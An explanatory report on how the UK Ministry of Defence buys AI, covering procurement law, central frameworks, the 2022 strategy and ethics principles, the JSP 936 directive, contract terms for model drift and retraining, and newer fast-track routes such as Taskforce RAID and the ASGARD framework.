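# How the UK Ministry of Defence Buys AI Outside the Crown Commercial Service

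## Who buys AI for the UK armed forces, and under what law?

The Ministry of Defence is the UK government department that runs and equips the armed forces. It buys artificial intelligence (AI) in several forms: software that sorts intelligence data, tools that help engineers maintain helicopters, specialist staff who build and test models, and AI built into larger equipment such as drones. Like most UK public bodies, the ministry can buy AI software through agreements that a central purchasing agency has already negotiated. It also has its own buying organisations and supplier lists, and the law sometimes lets it choose a supplier without competition.

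### The central purchasing agency

Until 2026 the central purchasing agency was the Crown Commercial Service (CCS), which belonged to the Cabinet Office. CCS specialised in goods and services that nearly every public body needs. It mainly used frameworks, which are agreements that admit a set of suppliers on stated terms so that a council, hospital or department can order from them without running a full tender. About £33 billion of public spending went through CCS agreements in the year to March 2025, according to IT Channel Oxygen's *Greater value for the nation* (2025).

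On 1 April 2026 the government merged the Crown Commercial Service (CCS) with several Cabinet Office commercial teams to form the Government Commercial Agency. Every CCS framework keeps its legal force and existing orders remain valid, according to the agency's *Crown Commercial Service (CCS)*.

### Who decides, who pays and who signs

Inside defence, the people who want an AI system, the people who release the money and the people who sign the contract usually work in different places. Under the Ministry of Defence's *Accounting Officer System Statement* (2026), the Director General Commercial and Industry, the ministry's most senior commercial official, holds the authority to enter into contracts and delegates it through commercial licences. Only commercial staff with the right level of licence may commit the ministry to a contract, so a general or a data scientist can choose a system but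 cannot sign for it.

Large purchases also need approval from the Investment Approvals Committee, which the Director General Finance normally chairs. The committee refers the most expensive, novel or contentious cases to ministers and the Treasury, and leaves smaller ones to finance officers in the ministry's main divisions. A fairly cheap AI project can therefore still reach ministers and the Treasury if it is novel or contentious enough.

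Policy on AI has been more scattered. In its 2022 Defence AI Strategy, the Ministry of Defence wrote that AI had "no single overall owner". Head Office set policy, and each part of defence pursued the AI most relevant to it. At a 2024 Defence Sub-Committee session, *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence*, MPs asked who was in charge. Paul Lincoln, then the ministry's second permanent secretary, described a hub that set standards and spokes that met their own requirements. Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, then deputy commander of UK Strategic Command, said units were tempted to buy their own cloud services and tools, adding that "we do a lot of that".

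The main bodies divide the work as follows.

| Body | Sets policy? | Advises? | Funds? | Signs contracts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial function | Yes, on purchasing | Yes | No | Yes, through licensed officers |
| National Armaments Director Group | Yes, on how defence acquires equipment | Yes | Yes, from its own budget | Yes, through its commercial staff |
| Defence Equipment and Support | No | Yes | Mostly spends the forces' money | Yes |
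| Defence AI Centre | Good practice only | Yes, its main job | Some projects | No |
| UK Defence Innovation | No | Yes | Yes, its main job | Yes, through commercial staff |

The National Armaments Director Group dates from March 2025 and now contains all the other bodies in the table. Rupert Pearce has led it since October 2025. The Ministry of Defence's *National Armaments Director Group* lists the new names the Group has given several of its parts. The commercial function, for example, is now National Armaments Commercial and Industry, and Defence Digital, which ran the ministry's IT, is now National Armaments Digital and Data. Older contracts use the previous names.

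Defence Equipment and Support is the biggest buyer of military equipment. In the year to March 2026 it placed 609 contracts, managed 2,555 in all, and spent £13.257 billion on equipment and support for its customers in the forces, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026). It joined the Group fully on 1 April 2026 but remains an executive agency, a unit with its own chief executive and accounts, for at least another year. Because it buys ships, aircraft and missiles, most of the AI it buys is probably built into other equipment. Stand-alone AI software fits more naturally with the digital teams, whose commercial staff listed AI among their portfolios in the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Digital Commercial*. The commercial function also has a team for new technology, Commercial X. In 2025 it had more than 40 officers working on 434 projects across the forces and the buying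 organisations, according to DSEI, the London arms fair.

The Defence AI Centre works out what it needs and helps to pick the supplier, but the Ministry of Defence is the legal buyer, and a licensed commercial officer has to sign the contract. The Centre began work in 2022 with a remit to promote AI, provide shared services and expertise, and develop projects, according to the ministry's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre*. By August 2026 the ministry was calling it the "centre for AI delivery", in *NAD Group appoints new Chief Digital and Information Officer*. The Centre plans competitions and is the customer for several contracts. With Commercial X, it has also written a training package on how to buy AI. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the package important early work that cannot match the volume of buying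 ahead.

UK Defence Innovation funds new technology and tries to move it into service. It runs open calls for proposals and has a ring-fenced budget and a mandate to buy commercial products quickly. It launched on 1 July 2025 as a merger of several bodies. UK Defence Innovation's *A new era for Defence Innovation* lists them, including the Defence and Security Accelerator, which ran funding competitions, and the Defence Innovation Unit.

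The Defence Innovation Unit is easily confused with the well-known American Defense Innovation Unit, which the Pentagon set up in 2015 to bring commercial technology into the US forces. The British unit sat in the ministry's Head Office, according to techUK's *MOD launches UK Defence Innovation and StratCom renamed* (2025). *Defence Innovation*, a set of ministry slides, lists Amin as the unit's deputy head for engagement and skills. The unit later merged into UK Defence Innovation. Markson's *Government announces new defence innovation body* (2025) reports that the government's March 2025 announcement also called the new organisation a "defence innovation unit".

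### The law

The general law is the Procurement Act 2023, in force since 24 February 2025. Before then, defence purchases fell under the Defence and Security Public Contracts Regulations 2011, and most civil purchases under the Public Contracts Regulations 2015. The Act replaced both with a single regime but kept some special provisions for defence. One of them lets the ministry change an existing defence contract to take advantage of new technology, which is useful when an AI model goes out of date in months. Tenders that began under the earlier regulations stay under them, as do orders from frameworks of that period.

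By default, the buyer holds a competition. It publishes a tender notice, assesses the bids against stated criteria and chooses the most advantageous one, which need not be the cheapest. Under the Act, the buyer can use a one-stage open procedure or design its own "competitive flexible procedure". The flexible procedure suits AI because the buyer can include a stage in which rival models run on the same test data. The Ministry of Defence's policy is to seek competition "not only where the law requires it, but also wherever feasible".

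Under a framework, most of the competition happens at the start, when suppliers compete for a place. Buyers then place orders, often called call-offs, either after a short competition among the members or, if the framework's terms allow it, directly with one of them. In a dynamic market, by contrast, any supplier that meets the conditions can join at any time, and the buyer runs a competition among the members for each contract.

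A direct award is a contract for a chosen supplier with no competition at all. The Act permits it only on listed grounds. For software the relevant ones are likely to be these:

- Only one supplier can do the work, for technical reasons or because it holds the intellectual property, and no reasonable alternative exists.
- The ministry needs more from an existing supplier, and a switch would bring incompatible systems and disproportionate technical difficulty.
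- The contract is for a prototype or other novel development.
- The need is extremely urgent, for reasons the buyer could not have foreseen.

Before making a direct award, the buyer must normally publish a transparency notice with its justification, so that rivals can object. The second ground matters for AI buying because one purchase can help to justify the next. The ministry's £240.6 million contract with Palantir, a US data-software company, was a direct award.

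The ministry can exempt a contract from the Act altogether if it determines that national security requires it. The duties to compete and to publish notices may then no longer apply. This gives the ministry much more freedom than a direct award, which is still covered by the Act and leaves a public record.

When there is no competition, a different statute protects the price. The Defence Reform Act 2014 created rules for "single source" defence contracts, those that the ministry lets without competition, and applied them at first to contracts worth £5 million or more. The standard formula is:

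price = allowable costs + (profit rate × allowable costs)

The supplier has to show that its costs are appropriate, attributable to the contract and reasonable. The profit rate starts from a baseline that the Secretary of State sets each year on the advice of the Single Source Regulations Office, a public body. The office can also make binding decisions on price if the two sides disagree. In a hypothetical contract with allowable costs of £10 million and a profit rate of 8 per cent, the ministry would pay £10.8 million.

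The pricing formula is harder to apply to a software licence than to a frigate. A software company may have spent most of its money years before the ministry's contract, and one more copy costs it almost nothing, so it is hard to tell which costs belong to the contract. Since April 2024 the regulations have allowed other pricing methods in some cases, including a market price where the supplier sells the same product commercially.

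### How much goes through CCS agreements?

The Ministry of Defence buys some of its AI outside the Crown Commercial Service (CCS), but its Defence AI Centre has also relied on CCS agreements. In 2023 the ministry ordered cloud support for the Centre from BAE Systems Applied Intelligence through G-Cloud 13, the CCS framework for cloud services. The order was worth £1 million and ran for ten months, according to the ministry's *DAIC-Digital Ops Data & Analytic Enablers* (2023). The Centre also sought a partner to help develop AI concepts under another CCS agreement, RM1043.8, according to Stotles' *Defence AI Centre Agile Delivery Partner*.

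The sums have since grown. Contracts Finder (2025), a government website for contract notices, records a £19 million order for AI, modelling and simulation teams that runs from June 2025 to May 2028. Stotles' *Enterprise AI, Modelling and Simulation Core and Embedded Teams* lists PA Consulting as the supplier. The order came through a framework for digital and IT professionals that carries a CCS reference number. A notice on Find a Tender, the government's main tender website, shows that the Centre also planned a competition in five lots through the CCS purchasing system for AI. The result appears to be a £17.5 million award for AI technical support, also recorded on Find a Tender, which drew 49 tenders and went to Capgemini, Deloitte, Applied Data Science Partners, Rowden Technologies and Advai.

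These contracts are mostly for staff, cloud services and technical help. The three with known values total £37.5 million, less than a sixth of the value of the Palantir contract. There are too few notices to estimate the central agency's share of all defence AI spending, but they suggest that the ministry uses central agreements for expertise and support that a civilian department might also want, and is more likely to use its own routes for AI products with a military purpose.

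One competition that opened in September 2026 used defence's own route instead of a CCS agreement. Suppliers had to join the Commercial X Dynamic Market and register on the AI Model Arena, the Defence AI Centre's platform for testing models (Ministry of Defence, 2026).

### One purchase, several routes

Suppose the Army wants to spend £12 million over three years on software that picks out vehicles in drone video. Whichever procurement route it uses, the project needs financial approval and a licensed commercial officer. It also needs a Risk and Complexity Assessment, which the ministry requires for every programme above £10 million.

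If a suitable product is already on a CCS framework, the officer can invite the relevant members to bid, then place an order on the framework's terms. This is probably the least work, but the framework has to cover what the Army wants, and a small firm with a better model may not be a member.

That firm could join the Commercial X Dynamic Market and compete there. In the September 2026 competition, for example, suppliers had from 16 September to 11 October for a first stage built around a dataset, then from 14 to 30 October for joint development work, with a third stage due in early 2027. A full tender under the Act would be open to every eligible company, and the ministry would set the timetable.

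If no finished product exists, UK Defence Innovation could fund several prototypes. The Army would still need a lawful way to buy the winner in quantity, unless the original competition had covered that purchase. The software could also come as part of a new drone. In that case, Defence Equipment and Support would sign a contract with the drone's manufacturer, which would choose the AI supplier, and the Army might never compare the rival models.

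For a direct award, the officer would have to show that a legal ground applied, for instance that only one company's software could work with the Army's existing system. The ministry would publish a transparency notice, and at £12 million the single-source price rules would ordinarily apply. If the video came from a secret programme, the ministry might invoke the national security exemption and publish nothing. That exemption from the Procurement Act would not by itself exempt the contract from the price rules, which come from the 2014 Act.

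## What did the 2022 strategy and ethics policy ask of buyers, and did contracts follow?

Procurement law governs how the Army may choose a supplier for its drone-video software, while the ministry's AI policy covers what the Army should ask that supplier for. The ministry set out that policy in two documents in June 2022, and in November 2024 an internal directive, JSP 936, turned much of it into rules for ministry staff. Those rules bind suppliers only if a contract repeats them, and in 2026 the ministry's standard contract terms still did not cover much of what makes up an AI system.

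### The 2022 strategy

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) divided AI into two groups. "AI Now" meant mature technology that needs little or no change for military use, such as software that manages personnel, plans maintenance or combines intelligence data. "AI Next" meant research that might give the forces a decisive edge in war.

For AI Now, buyers were to look first to proven commercial products. Local teams would choose them, and the Defence AI Centre would keep the projects coherent. AI Next carried more technical and policy risk, so the ministry expected to lead it centrally, at first through its science and technology programme. The ministry assumed it could open most AI Now purchases to suppliers worldwide, but thought AI Next might need technology based in the UK.

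The strategy also called for commercial and intellectual property plans that would serve later purchases and operations, and asked teams to consider long-term support from the start. A team that pays for a prototype should therefore already know who will own the finished model and how the forces could buy it in quantity. The ministry said it would only "explore" making new equipment programmes "AI ready", for example by equipping ships and vehicles to process sensor data on board.

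The ministry also promised AI companies that it would tell them early how it meant to use their products, speed up contracting, and open up more of its data, computing power and test facilities. It would favour open architectures, which let parts from different suppliers work together, to avoid vendor lock-in, where leaving a supplier would cost too much or take too long. In return, it expected suppliers to disclose their systems' limitations, prove that the systems worked alongside other companies' products, and stay accountable for the systems throughout their lives. The ministry meant to put these expectations in codes of conduct, so a company that ignored them would not have broken a contract.

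### The five principles

The Ministry of Defence published *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) alongside the strategy. It contains five ethical principles for all defence AI, from office software to weapons. The ministry developed them over more than 18 months with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, and consulted over 100 experts. The right-hand column below applies each principle to the Army's vehicle-recognition software.

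| Principle | What it requires | What it means for the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centricity | Assess the system's good and bad effects on people throughout its life | Work out whom the software affects, from the analyst to people near a possible target, before choosing a product |
| Responsibility | Make clear which humans are responsible and how they exercise control | Decide who can overrule the model or switch it off, and buy the controls to do so |
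| Understanding | Make sure the relevant people understand the system and its outputs well enough | Ask for known weaknesses and measures of uncertainty as well as a demonstration |
| Bias and harm mitigation | Actively reduce unexpected bias and harm, including when the system changes or moves | Ask what footage the supplier trained on, and test the model on the places where the Army will use it |
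| Reliability | Show that the system is reliable, robust and secure | Set performance targets and test against them, including with attempts to fool the model |

The policy contains no list of forbidden products, and the ministry did not rule out AI in weapons. Officials compared AI to electricity, whose hazards engineers deal with in design, manufacture and use, rather than starting a major system by debating whether electricity makes it unsafe. The policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That could mean live supervision or limits that people set in advance. International law also requires a legal review when a state acquires a new weapon.

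Without a list, a buyer has to gather evidence for each use, and the same model might be acceptable for counting parked lorries but not for choosing targets. The supplier holds much of that evidence. The 2022 policy, quoted in *The UK's AI Principles*, acknowledged this by stating that the need for understanding had to reach "beyond the MOD, to commercial suppliers".

### From principles to rules

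The UK Ministry of Defence published *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), better known as JSP 936, more than two years later. All ministry staff must apply it. It covers image recognition, planning tools and language models for personnel work, but not predictive text on phones or office assistants in low-risk use. It uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended practice, and the difference matters a good deal for contracts.

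Every AI use gets one of five ethical risk ratings, based on how likely and how serious the harm would be once safeguards are working. Minor and moderate risks stay within the organisation concerned. Major risks go to a defence-wide body such as the Investment Approvals Committee. Severe and critical risks go to the second permanent secretary or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. The rating also depends on the contract. A team has probably rated the risk too low if it counts regular retraining as a safeguard but has no contractual right to make the supplier do it.

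JSP 936 requires staff to make suppliers demonstrate their competence and justify their confidence in any third-party software. It also requires a record of where all training and test data came from. The ministry must have the same confidence in AI from outside as in AI it builds itself.

The wording on ownership and access is weaker. Contract terms "should consider" long-term support, including access to data, algorithms and models, and should make clear who owns the intellectual property. Buyers should also check whether foreign export controls would limit the ministry's freedom to "maintain, modify, upgrade and operate the AI". Buyers have to find out where the training data came from, but they do not have to obtain the data or the right to change the model.

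A cover note makes the whole of JSP 936 more flexible still. It describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. It says teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to do so.

The ministry has since set up some of the missing roles and processes. By October 2025, 17 defence organisations had each nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer, a senior leader who makes sure the organisation has proper controls on AI and submits a yearly statement backed by evidence. These officers do not test or certify systems themselves. For that, the Defence AI Centre has an assurance framework with a risk assessment process, a set of questions and a template for a model card, which is a standard summary of a model's purpose and weaknesses.

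The Centre's AI Model Arena tests models in realistic military settings and against attempts to disrupt them. CSIS describes it as a pilot with no permanent status and notes that there is no set process for using its results in later monitoring. But the ministry has begun using it in real purchases, such as the September 2026 competition.

Some of the guidance is hard for newcomers to obtain. Part 2 of JSP 936, the toolkit for assessing ethical risk, was not publicly available in 2025, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page from a discussion tool made with the ministry's science laboratory. The practitioner's handbook that the 2022 strategy promised seems to exist. The law firm Burges Salmon describes an "AIPH" that calls for business, technical and user representatives to take part in testing, and advises suppliers to involve a similar mix of people.

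The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) include the line "Responsible AI is not free" and list training, skills and technical assurance among the items to budget for.

### Did contracts follow?

Public evidence suggests that contracts mostly did not follow. The Defence Committee took over an inquiry that the Defence Sub-Committee had begun in 2024, after that year's general election. In January 2025 it reported a "say-do gap" in which the ministry talked about AI as a technology that would transform defence but treated it as "a novelty or a niche interest". MPs thought the 2022 strategy had the right aims but no clear action plans or measures of progress, and noted that it never defined "AI ready" equipment. The strategy required every part of defence to respond with AI plans within six months, but two and a half years later only the Army had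 published a full AI strategy. The ministry had also missed one of the few dated targets, to provide cloud computing for Secret data by the end of 2022.

Witnesses said the vagueness affected buying. Keith Dear, who gave written evidence, argued that vagueness encouraged "PowerPoint deep" sales pitches while suppliers waited for funded purchases with clear specifications. The Adam Smith Institute, a think tank, contrasted the many speeches about AI with the very small number of contracts. Some other critics, such as Palantir, sell AI to the ministry and would gain from more orders. Most of the evidence predates JSP 936, and the committee thought it too early to judge whether the directive would bring more coherence.

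The government's reply to the committee described the Defence AI Centre's work on guidance and assurance, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). That report, a summary of the Responsible AI Senior Officers' first statements, puts responsible AI at a "formative stage" in the ministry. Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, but the biggest problem in all the statements was a shortage of qualified people. Organisations also reported "a pressing need for more consistent contract terms". The ministry encouraged the officers to work on such terms with commercial teams, which suggests that no adequate standard set existed in October 2025. The report includes no examples of contracts and no count of how many had suitable clauses.

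The ministry builds its contracts from standard conditions called DEFCONs. CSIS explained in 2026 that the DEFCONs on intellectual property and technical data developed around patents, designs and technical documents. They do not cover training data, evaluation data or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it behaves). An officer can negotiate special terms, so individual contracts may be better than the standard conditions. But negotiating them takes time and some knowledge of AI, and the ministry is short of people with that knowledge.

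CSIS wants standard clauses that give the ministry suitable rights over each of these assets. A neutral third party would hold copies of the weights and training data in case the supplier failed or refused access. Suppliers would have to help move a system to a competitor and disclose which other companies' models and computing services it relied on. However, a small company's model may be most of what it owns, and CSIS accepts that existing intellectual property terms can put such firms at a disadvantage. Wider rights for the ministry could raise bid prices or reduce the number of bids.

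### A model that drifts

The difference between a rule for staff and a term in a contract is easiest to see after something goes wrong. Suppose the Army buys its vehicle-recognition model from a company that trained it mostly on summer footage. (The figures here are invented.)

Before the purchase, the Army takes legal advice, assesses the ethical risk and works out who must approve the project. If the output could help to direct weapons, the project may also have to go to the ministry's central AI policy unit. JSP 936 then requires the Army to define the conditions in which the model has to work, known as its operational design domain. Here that means particular cameras, heights, landscapes, seasons and types of vehicle.

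The contract should contain the same definition and set a target for each condition, such as finding 90 per cent of vehicles in snow and 90 per cent on dry ground. If the Army leaves out snow, the supplier can later argue that a model that fails in snow still meets the contract.

**Testing and acceptance.** The model must work across the full range of those conditions and behave safely outside them. JSP 936 also requires separate data for training, testing and final verification. The Army therefore needs footage the supplier has never seen, and a contract that makes acceptance and payment depend on how the model performs on it. The supplier must document its data sources and, if it started from an open-source model, explain why the Army can rely on that model.

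The model finds 92 per cent of vehicles at acceptance but only 71 per cent in its first winter abroad, a decline known as drift. JSP 936 requires the Army to monitor both the model and its surroundings, but only at an "appropriate" rate. Somebody has to check a sample of video by hand, because the software cannot count the vehicles it has missed. The contract should specify how often this happens and who pays, and give the Army access to the model's logs.

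If performance goes outside acceptable bounds, staff must take the system out of use until the right people have reviewed it. They don't need the supplier's consent to do this. But unless the contract lets the Army suspend payment or demand a repair, the Army may keep paying for software that its own rules forbid it to use.

The Army has the winter footage needed to retrain the model, but the company has the weights. If the Army has only a licence to run the software, it cannot retrain the model or hire a rival to do so, and the company can charge what it likes. To avoid this, the contract must either provide the rights and materials for someone else to retrain the model or oblige the company to do it at an agreed price. CSIS also recommends that the parties agree in advance who decides whether to retrain and what triggers that decision, such as a drop in accuracy or reports from operators.

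Ownership becomes more complicated because the new model contains both the company's earlier work and something learned from the Army's video. The contract should settle who owns the result and whether the company may sell it to others. Under JSP 936, a model trained on classified data takes at least the same classification. If the winter footage is secret, the company will need cleared staff and secure premises for the work. If the company is foreign, export controls might restrict what the Army can do with the new version.

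**Return to service.** JSP 936 requires tests of old and new behaviour after an update, because a model can lose earlier skills as it learns new ones. The retrained version might find 91 per cent of vehicles in snow but only 80 per cent in desert. The contract should therefore require the company's retrained model to pass the original tests again as well as the winter ones, and let the Army go back to the previous version for desert work.

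Full requalification after every update could take longer than the winter. CSIS suggests a faster process for routine retraining within the original operating conditions, and fuller checks for material changes such as a move into new conditions. Whether snow counts as a new condition depends on how the Army defined the original conditions before buying the system.

### The June 2026 letter

On 10 June 2026 John Healey, then Defence Secretary, and four other defence leaders wrote to all staff about AI. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026) promises a new "Defence Strategic Approach to AI", with detailed action plans from each area of defence. This partly answers the committee's complaint about the 2022 strategy, although that strategy also relied on each part of defence to write its own plans. The letter gave no publication date,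 and it is unclear whether the new approach has appeared since.

The letter also announced Taskforce RAID, which is meant to get AI to the front line quickly. For buyers, the most relevant commitment is to "look to create" a fast, modular way of buying that avoids vendor lock-in and lets products from several suppliers work together. The ministry had made a similar promise about open architectures four years earlier. The leaders also wanted to work with the government's AI Security Institute to explore ways to evaluate any supplier's model quickly. They did not mention rights to training data or model weights.

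They did want staff to have the most advanced AI models at every level of classification as soon as possible, and planned to work with the US government on access to American ones. Companies that sell such models usually keep the weights to themselves, so the ministry may find it hard to get both the best models and the freedom to modify them in the same contract.

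## How has the ministry tried to buy AI faster since 2025?

The ministry was already trying to buy faster when defence leaders promised a fast, modular way of buying in June 2026. Since 2025 it has set time limits for contracts, given an innovation body its own budget and opened several new routes for AI suppliers. Most of the money is still only planned or set as a spending limit, and most of the known contracts from the new routes are worth a few million pounds each.

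### The old process

The ministry manages equipment through a cycle called CADMID, after the initials of its six stages. *The Acquisition Lifecycle* (Ministry of Defence, 2024) applies the cycle to systems and services as well as products.

1. **Concept:** the ministry works out what the forces need and what might provide it.
2. **Assessment:** staff compare the options, with their costs and risks.
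3. **Demonstration:** the supplier develops the design and shows that it works.
4. **Manufacture:** the supplier builds the equipment in quantity.
5. **In-service:** the forces use, maintain and upgrade it.
6. **Disposal:** the ministry sells or scraps it. For a service, with nothing physical to scrap, this stage is called termination.

Projects usually need approval at the start and end of the assessment stage. The second approval, called Main Gate, commits the ministry to a major project, according to Overt Defense's *British Defence Acquisition* (2020).

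This order of stages suits a frigate, because design mistakes become very expensive once a shipyard starts cutting steel. Software has almost no manufacture stage, and much of the work on a model comes after delivery. If the Army spent two years comparing vehicle-recognition models before Main Gate, suppliers would probably have replaced all of them by the time it chose one. Staff can go back to earlier stages, and a 2024 reform added a "Spiral" route for buying in repeated steps. But CSIS notes that AI still goes through CADMID rather than a separate process.

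CSIS also puts the previous average time to award a contract worth more than £20 million at 6.5 years. In October 2025 Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, gave averages of six years for major projects and three for upgrades, according to Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025), a record of written answers. John Healey, then Defence Secretary, had also said in February that a large programme took six years. He blamed a system with "11 checkers for every one decision-maker", Forces News reported. These averages mostly describe large equipment, so they are a poor baseline for a software purchase.

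### Three months to a contract

On 1 April 2026 the National Armaments Director Group launched a segmented model, which sets a different target for each type of purchase. The government's 2025 Strategic Defence Review had recommended it.

| Segment | Examples | Earlier average | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major platforms | Tanks, frigates, aircraft | Six years | Two years |
| Modular upgrades | Communications, sensors, weapons | Three years | One year |
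| Rapid commercial exploitation | Software, AI, off-the-shelf drones | Not given | Three months |

AI that comes inside a new frigate will presumably follow the ship's two-year target.

Time to contract runs from when the ministry identifies a requirement to when a supplier is under contract, according to the UK Defence Journal. Delivery, testing and training come later. When an MP asked whether the rapid segment would have a target for the whole process, the ministry replied that it would set targets for time to contract, according to Beyond the Vote, an archive of parliamentary questions.

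The target's starting point is also fairly easy to move. If an Army unit ran trials for eight months before anybody wrote down a requirement, a contract signed twelve weeks after the requirement was written would still meet the target. Funding can cause another delay. *The Defence Investment Plan* (Ministry of Defence, 2026) allows work on certain new capabilities to begin only when the ministry's top official judges them affordable and deliverable. That rule seems to be aimed at large programmes, but the wait for the plan itself delayed decisions of every size. The plan was due in autumn 2025 (Public Accounts Committee, 2026) and came out on 30 June 2026. The three-month route therefore opened before suppliers could see what the ministry planned to buy.

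In its answers, the ministry has not identified any AI contract that met the target. In October 2025 it was still defining the rapid segment and planned no spending through it that financial year, apart from possible pilots, according to Parallel Parliament. A month later Pollard gave no date for meeting the targets, according to the same site. When an MP asked in September 2026 what share of major platforms now reached contract within two years, Pollard gave no figure, the UK Defence Journal reported.

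Pollard said that more than 300 procurements had used at least one of six "commercial pathways" since March 2025. These are ready-made approaches for certain kinds of purchase, including urgent needs, digital technology and small suppliers. Teams choose their own pathway, and a purchase that follows one can still take a year. For example, the Commercial X competition that opened on 16 September 2026 has a third stage due in early 2027, so a contract at the end of that stage would come more than three months after the opening, not counting preparation.

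Chatham House's *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025) calls three months a "challenging target" that will need a different appetite for risk. In *Segmentation Shake Up*, an article for the law firm Burges Salmon, Laura Tudor warns that buyers in a hurry may narrow the field too early or leave necessary work out of the contract. For example, the Army could sign a contract for its vehicle-recognition software on time but fail to include testing in snow.

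### UK Defence Innovation

UK Defence Innovation has a ring-fenced budget of £400 million a year, or £1.6 billion over the four years to March 2030. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Industrial Strategy* (2025) promised it "independence from standard MOD procurement rules". The organisation can stop a failing project, move the money elsewhere and take more commercial risk than an ordinary programme. But the ministry can waive only its own rules, so purchases under the Procurement Act still need a competition or a legal ground for a direct award.

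A rapid innovation team within the organisation looks for commercial technology to meet urgent needs. In 2025 its competitions covered cheap one-way attack drones and small drones that pilots fly through an onboard camera. The organisation also helped fund Proteus, a full-size uncrewed helicopter that Leonardo built in Yeovil under a £60 million Royal Navy programme. Proteus, which has flown only as a demonstrator, uses sensors and software to perceive its surroundings and make decisions.

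The ministry aims to spend at least 10 per cent of its equipment procurement budget on novel technology from 2026-27. The investment plan puts the share at 12 per cent in the first year and 16 per cent by 2029-30. Annual spending on AI and autonomy is due to rise from £380 million to £1.3 billion over the same period.

The 10 per cent target is easier to meet than it sounds. Pollard said in February 2026 that a significant number of existing programmes would count towards it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Defence Equipment* (2026). In the first year, £910 million of the £2.1 billion total falls under "Other". The four programmes that the plan lists specifically under AI come to only £300 million over four years:

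- £100 million for Taskforce RAID
- £100 million for Project FRONTIER, which provides decision-support software, and related work
- £80 million for software to help Army commanders
- £20 million for processing underwater surveillance data

Much of the other AI money probably goes on drones, aircraft and ships with AI inside them.

### Commercial X and the Tech Scaler

Commercial X probably gets most of its money from the programmes it buys for. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Commercial X*, the organisation's officers have "new freedoms" and simpler governance, and develop procurement routes for small firms that would struggle with a normal defence tender.

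The largest contract in one set of awards to young British companies was worth £4 million, according to the UK government's *Government backing future British defence unicorns as new contracts awarded*. All the winners were founded after 2011, and most were less than six years old. The investment plan provides up to £100 million over four years for additional accelerated contracts with British technology firms that have done little or no business with the ministry.

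Commercial X also works through an intermediary, Constellia, which runs a framework for innovative suppliers. Rob Levene, who chairs Constellia and so has an interest in promoting the framework, cited 13 companies as proof that small businesses could win work quickly this way, Maggiani reported on the trade site Defence Online.

The Defence Tech Scaler, a pilot from the 2025 industrial strategy, is for firms whose software already works and needs wider adoption. Suppliers get a list of the requirements they must meet, access to ministry data and help with security clearance. The ministry signed enterprise agreements, which license software across a whole organisation, with Adarga, Hadean, Oxford Dynamics and WhiteSpace. The agreements are worth up to £50 million in total, according to Defence Connect's *United Kingdom announces overhaul of defence industry reform*. The final value could be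 lower because a supplier may depend on individual units to place orders.

### The ASGARD framework

ASGARD is the Army's programme to find and strike targets faster. Sensors detect a possible target, people and software decide what to do about it, and a weapon or other system acts. The Army buys AI for the decision step mainly through the Digital Decision Accelerators for Defence framework. The framework is "open", meaning the ministry will reopen the supplier list from time to time, so a firm that missed the first competition can try again before the agreement expires.

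The ministry estimated the framework's value at £180 million in its June 2025 planning notice and gave the same figure when it announced the winners. In the award notice, reproduced in Stotles' *Digital Decision Accelerators for Defence (DDAD), UK6 Contract Award Notification (CAN)*, the ministry calls this sum a ceiling for the first four years "rather than any spending commitment". CSIS puts the value at £900 million, as does the UK Defence Journal's *MOD sets out £900m framework for AI decision tools*, which reported on a change to the tender. The larger sum might allow for extensions, although the UK Defence Journal described it as a four-year value too. £180 million is the safer figure because it comes from the notice that closed the competition.

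CSIS's count of 26 suppliers matches the award notice. Fourteen of them are small or medium-sized UK firms. They have won the right to compete for orders but are not guaranteed any.

In the one order on record, the ministry signed a £4.268 million contract, before VAT, on 26 February 2026 with Rowden Technologies, a British engineering company, as its design and systems integration partner. The first term lasted only until 31 March, with an option for another year, according to procurement data from the Cabinet Office (2026). The ministry set no performance indicators specific to this order and relied on the framework's general ones and the contract's acceptance criteria.

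The ministry published its first notice about the framework on 23 May 2025, so the first recorded order took about nine months. Later orders could be much quicker because the suppliers have already competed for their places. If the ministry times each order from its own start, many contracts could be awarded within three months. That would be a real gain for the Army, but the figure would exclude the time spent setting up the framework.

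### Taskforce RAID

Taskforce RAID has £100 million over four years and reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces. It works in sprints of six to nine months on military planning, intelligence analysis, drone swarms and the electromagnetic environment.

The UK government's announcement *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* states that the taskforce has "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls". It does not list the controls, so it is hard to judge how much time the exemptions save. It also says the taskforce will follow strict policies and assurance processes, which suggests that safety directives such as JSP 936 still apply. It does not mention any exemption from the Procurement Act.

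The taskforce has an online "Industry Front Door" where companies can submit ideas but cannot win a contract. According to the UK government's *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)*, it is solely for engagement, and any future purchase will go through "the appropriate commercial channels". Rowden was among the first partners. The £25 million the government mentioned alongside Rowden's name was a National Wealth Fund investment, not an order from the taskforce.

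Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton, the Chief of the Defence Staff, said at the launch that he did not want "another piece of window dressing". By December 2026, at least one contract was connected with the taskforce's work, although another scheme funded it.

### Arondite and swappable models

On 2 December 2026 the government announced a £3.1 million contract with Arondite, a British defence software company. The contract is part of a £180 million research and development scheme run by Sovereign AI, a government programme that backs British AI firms. The scheme serves the whole public sector, and its other initial winner, Doubleword, will work on cheaper computing for government AI.

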